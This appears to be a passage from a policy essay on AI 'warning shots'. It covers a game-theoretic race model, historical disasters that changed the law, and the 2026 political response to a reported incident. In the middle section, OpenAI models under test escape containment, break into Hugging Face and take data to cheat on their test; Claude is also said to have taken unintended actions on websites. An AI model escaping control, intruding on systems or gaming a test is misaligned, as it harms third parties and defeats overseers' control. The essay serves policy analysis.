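Suppose winning is worth 100, release costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 1,000. A developer that releases first can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10, or −130. One that lets its rival go first can expect −0.2 × 1,000, or −200, so going first is better by 70. Now suppose a warning shot convinces both developers that a catastrophe would cost 2,000. The figures become −330 and −400, and going first is still better by 70. The cost of the catastrophe cancels out because both developers bear it whichever one releases first.

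A warning can even speed up the race. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the advantage of going first from 170 to 270.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything and that a developer that waits is certain its rival will not. Tan also assumes that the warning changes only how bad developers think a catastrophe would be, although a model that escaped its developers' control would presumably make them doubt its safety too. In this example, the advantage of going first disappears if both developers come to think the chance of safety is only 10%. That would be a very large loss of confidence, so Tan's pessimistic conclusion still holds, but less strongly.

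Tan allows that a warning could work if it led governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose. Developers might have to deposit money before release and forfeit it if they released a system without an independent safety certificate, or they might agree to share the gains.

### Disasters that changed the law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls events of this kind "focusing events". They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible, and the public learns of them at about the same time as officials. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such events can push a problem up the agenda, but this depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use them to press for change.

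For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

The drug thalidomide is closer to a warning shot, at least for the United States. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, but the United States largely escaped because its regulator had held back approval. Congress still passed a major drug law in October 1962. The law is best known for requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs work, although thalidomide's problem was safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had already been promoting a drug bill, and the scandal helped it pass.

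These cases show that a disaster or near miss can change the law when a proposal already exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because I chose cases where it did.

A warning can also lead to the wrong response. Carlsmith noted that well-known nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and that this reduction plausibly did more harm than good.

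### OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face

Something close to the warning Carlsmith had described came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It had reduced their safeguards and placed them in what it called a "highly isolated environment", with limited access to an internal service for downloading approved software.

According to Booth, the models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to enter other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. The models inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, so they broke in and took information that helped them score higher. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

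The models had broken out of containment, entered computers without permission and cheated on their test, which covers most of Carlsmith's list. The damage was limited, and people disagreed about what the incident meant. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports that Soares told the Associated Press people had to take it as "a warning shot to not make them smarter". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that the same abilities help defenders, and that stories about dangerous models benefit a company that needs to raise money. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that the test environment had never been fully sealed, since the models could connect to a download service.

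The writer Gwern had predicted this sort of disagreement after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in 2023. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes him calling a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so someone can always call it a minor bug. In this case the public also lacked basic facts, such as how long the models had been running and what instructions they had.

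### Calls to slow down

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

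The letter does not mention Hugging Face. Its signatories worried that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it, and that no company or country would slow down alone. Gathering that many signatures probably took longer than a week, so the attack may have drawn attention to the letter without causing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did connect the two subjects. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports him saying that the industry might have to pace development so that society could "harden around these new capability levels".

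On 12 September Dario Amodei called on companies to slow down. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, was also warning of a loss of control. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, again with little visible damage.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises detailed proposals that Amodei published on 30 November. Under these proposals, Congress could require risk assessments and independent audits, place evaluators inside the companies, and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans,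 and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

Tan's model fits much of this. Companies that could not slow down alone without falling behind asked for rules that would bind their rivals too. Tan's model fits less well with Amodei's statement that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next AI model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, because a developer in Tan's race would not have accepted even a short delay.

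### Washington's response

The White House said it was monitoring the Hugging Face attack, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI about seven weeks after the disclosure. By mid-September, senators from both parties were discussing legislation in the Commerce Committee, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). But *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called agreement on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year".

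By then Trump was dismissing efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". House Speaker Mike Johnson largely deferred to the White House, while House Democrats met privately to discuss AI and Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a briefing for colleagues. Mark Warner, the Democratic senator from Virginia, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) notes that Congress and the White House acted quickly during the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic. Those were disasters already under way, and a warning shot puts much less pressure on legislators.

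On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By 2 December, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, which meant that Sanders's AI bill had not passed. David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies could afford the fixed costs.

### Who became more worried, and why

| Who | What they did in 2026 | What probably moved them |
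|---|---|---|
| White House | Voluntary early-access scheme in June, voluntary accord in September | New models' hacking ability, then pressure from the companies |
| AI company employees | July letter | The prospect of AI automating AI research |
| AI company leaders | Calls for binding rules | Rising capability and, for Altman at least, the July attack |
| Senator Hawley | Investigation of OpenAI | The July attack |
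| Congress as a whole | Talks, but no law by 2 December | Nothing strong enough yet |

Urgency returned first and most strongly among the people building the systems. It also returned among Democrats, some Republicans and the British government, though American law reflected it much less. Rising capability and insiders' testimony about it seem to have contributed more to this return than harm did. Trump signed the June order before the July attack, and the employees' letter was about what AI might soon do.

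The July attack is hard to classify because it did little harm and alarmed people mainly by showing what the models could do. The autumn's criminal attacks came too late to test whether a larger harm would lead Congress to act. Britain's cyber agency confirmed the rise in attacks only eight days before VandeHei and Allen's count.

### Deciding in advance what counts

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost no one is working on what to do when a warning shot comes, and suggests that ambiguous ones especially need preparation. The July attack showed how existing laws can miss ambiguous warning shots. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, the requirement covers only incidents that risk harm on the catastrophic scale the laws define. OpenAI therefore had no legal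 duty to disclose the attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the legislature's original version would have required disclosure, and that lobbying had weakened it.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a similar scale, defining an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. This definition is sensible for catastrophes, but a reporting rule based on it would miss warning shots, which are too small to qualify.

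Legislators could define reportable incidents by what a model did. A company would have to report, within a fixed number of days, any model that left its test environment or entered a computer system without permission. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's case in April. The law could also name an independent investigator with access to the records, so that the public would not have to rely on a company's account or its critics' suspicions.

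Governments could also settle the first response. For example, they might require a developer to suspend similar tests until the investigator was satisfied with the developer's containment and monitoring. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes much further, calling on governments to build the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide before anyone agrees to use them.

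Under a reporting duty, the companies that search hardest for incidents will report the most. If each report brings bad publicity or a long suspension, they will have a reason to search less. Legislators would have to make the consequences of concealing an incident much worse than those of reporting one.
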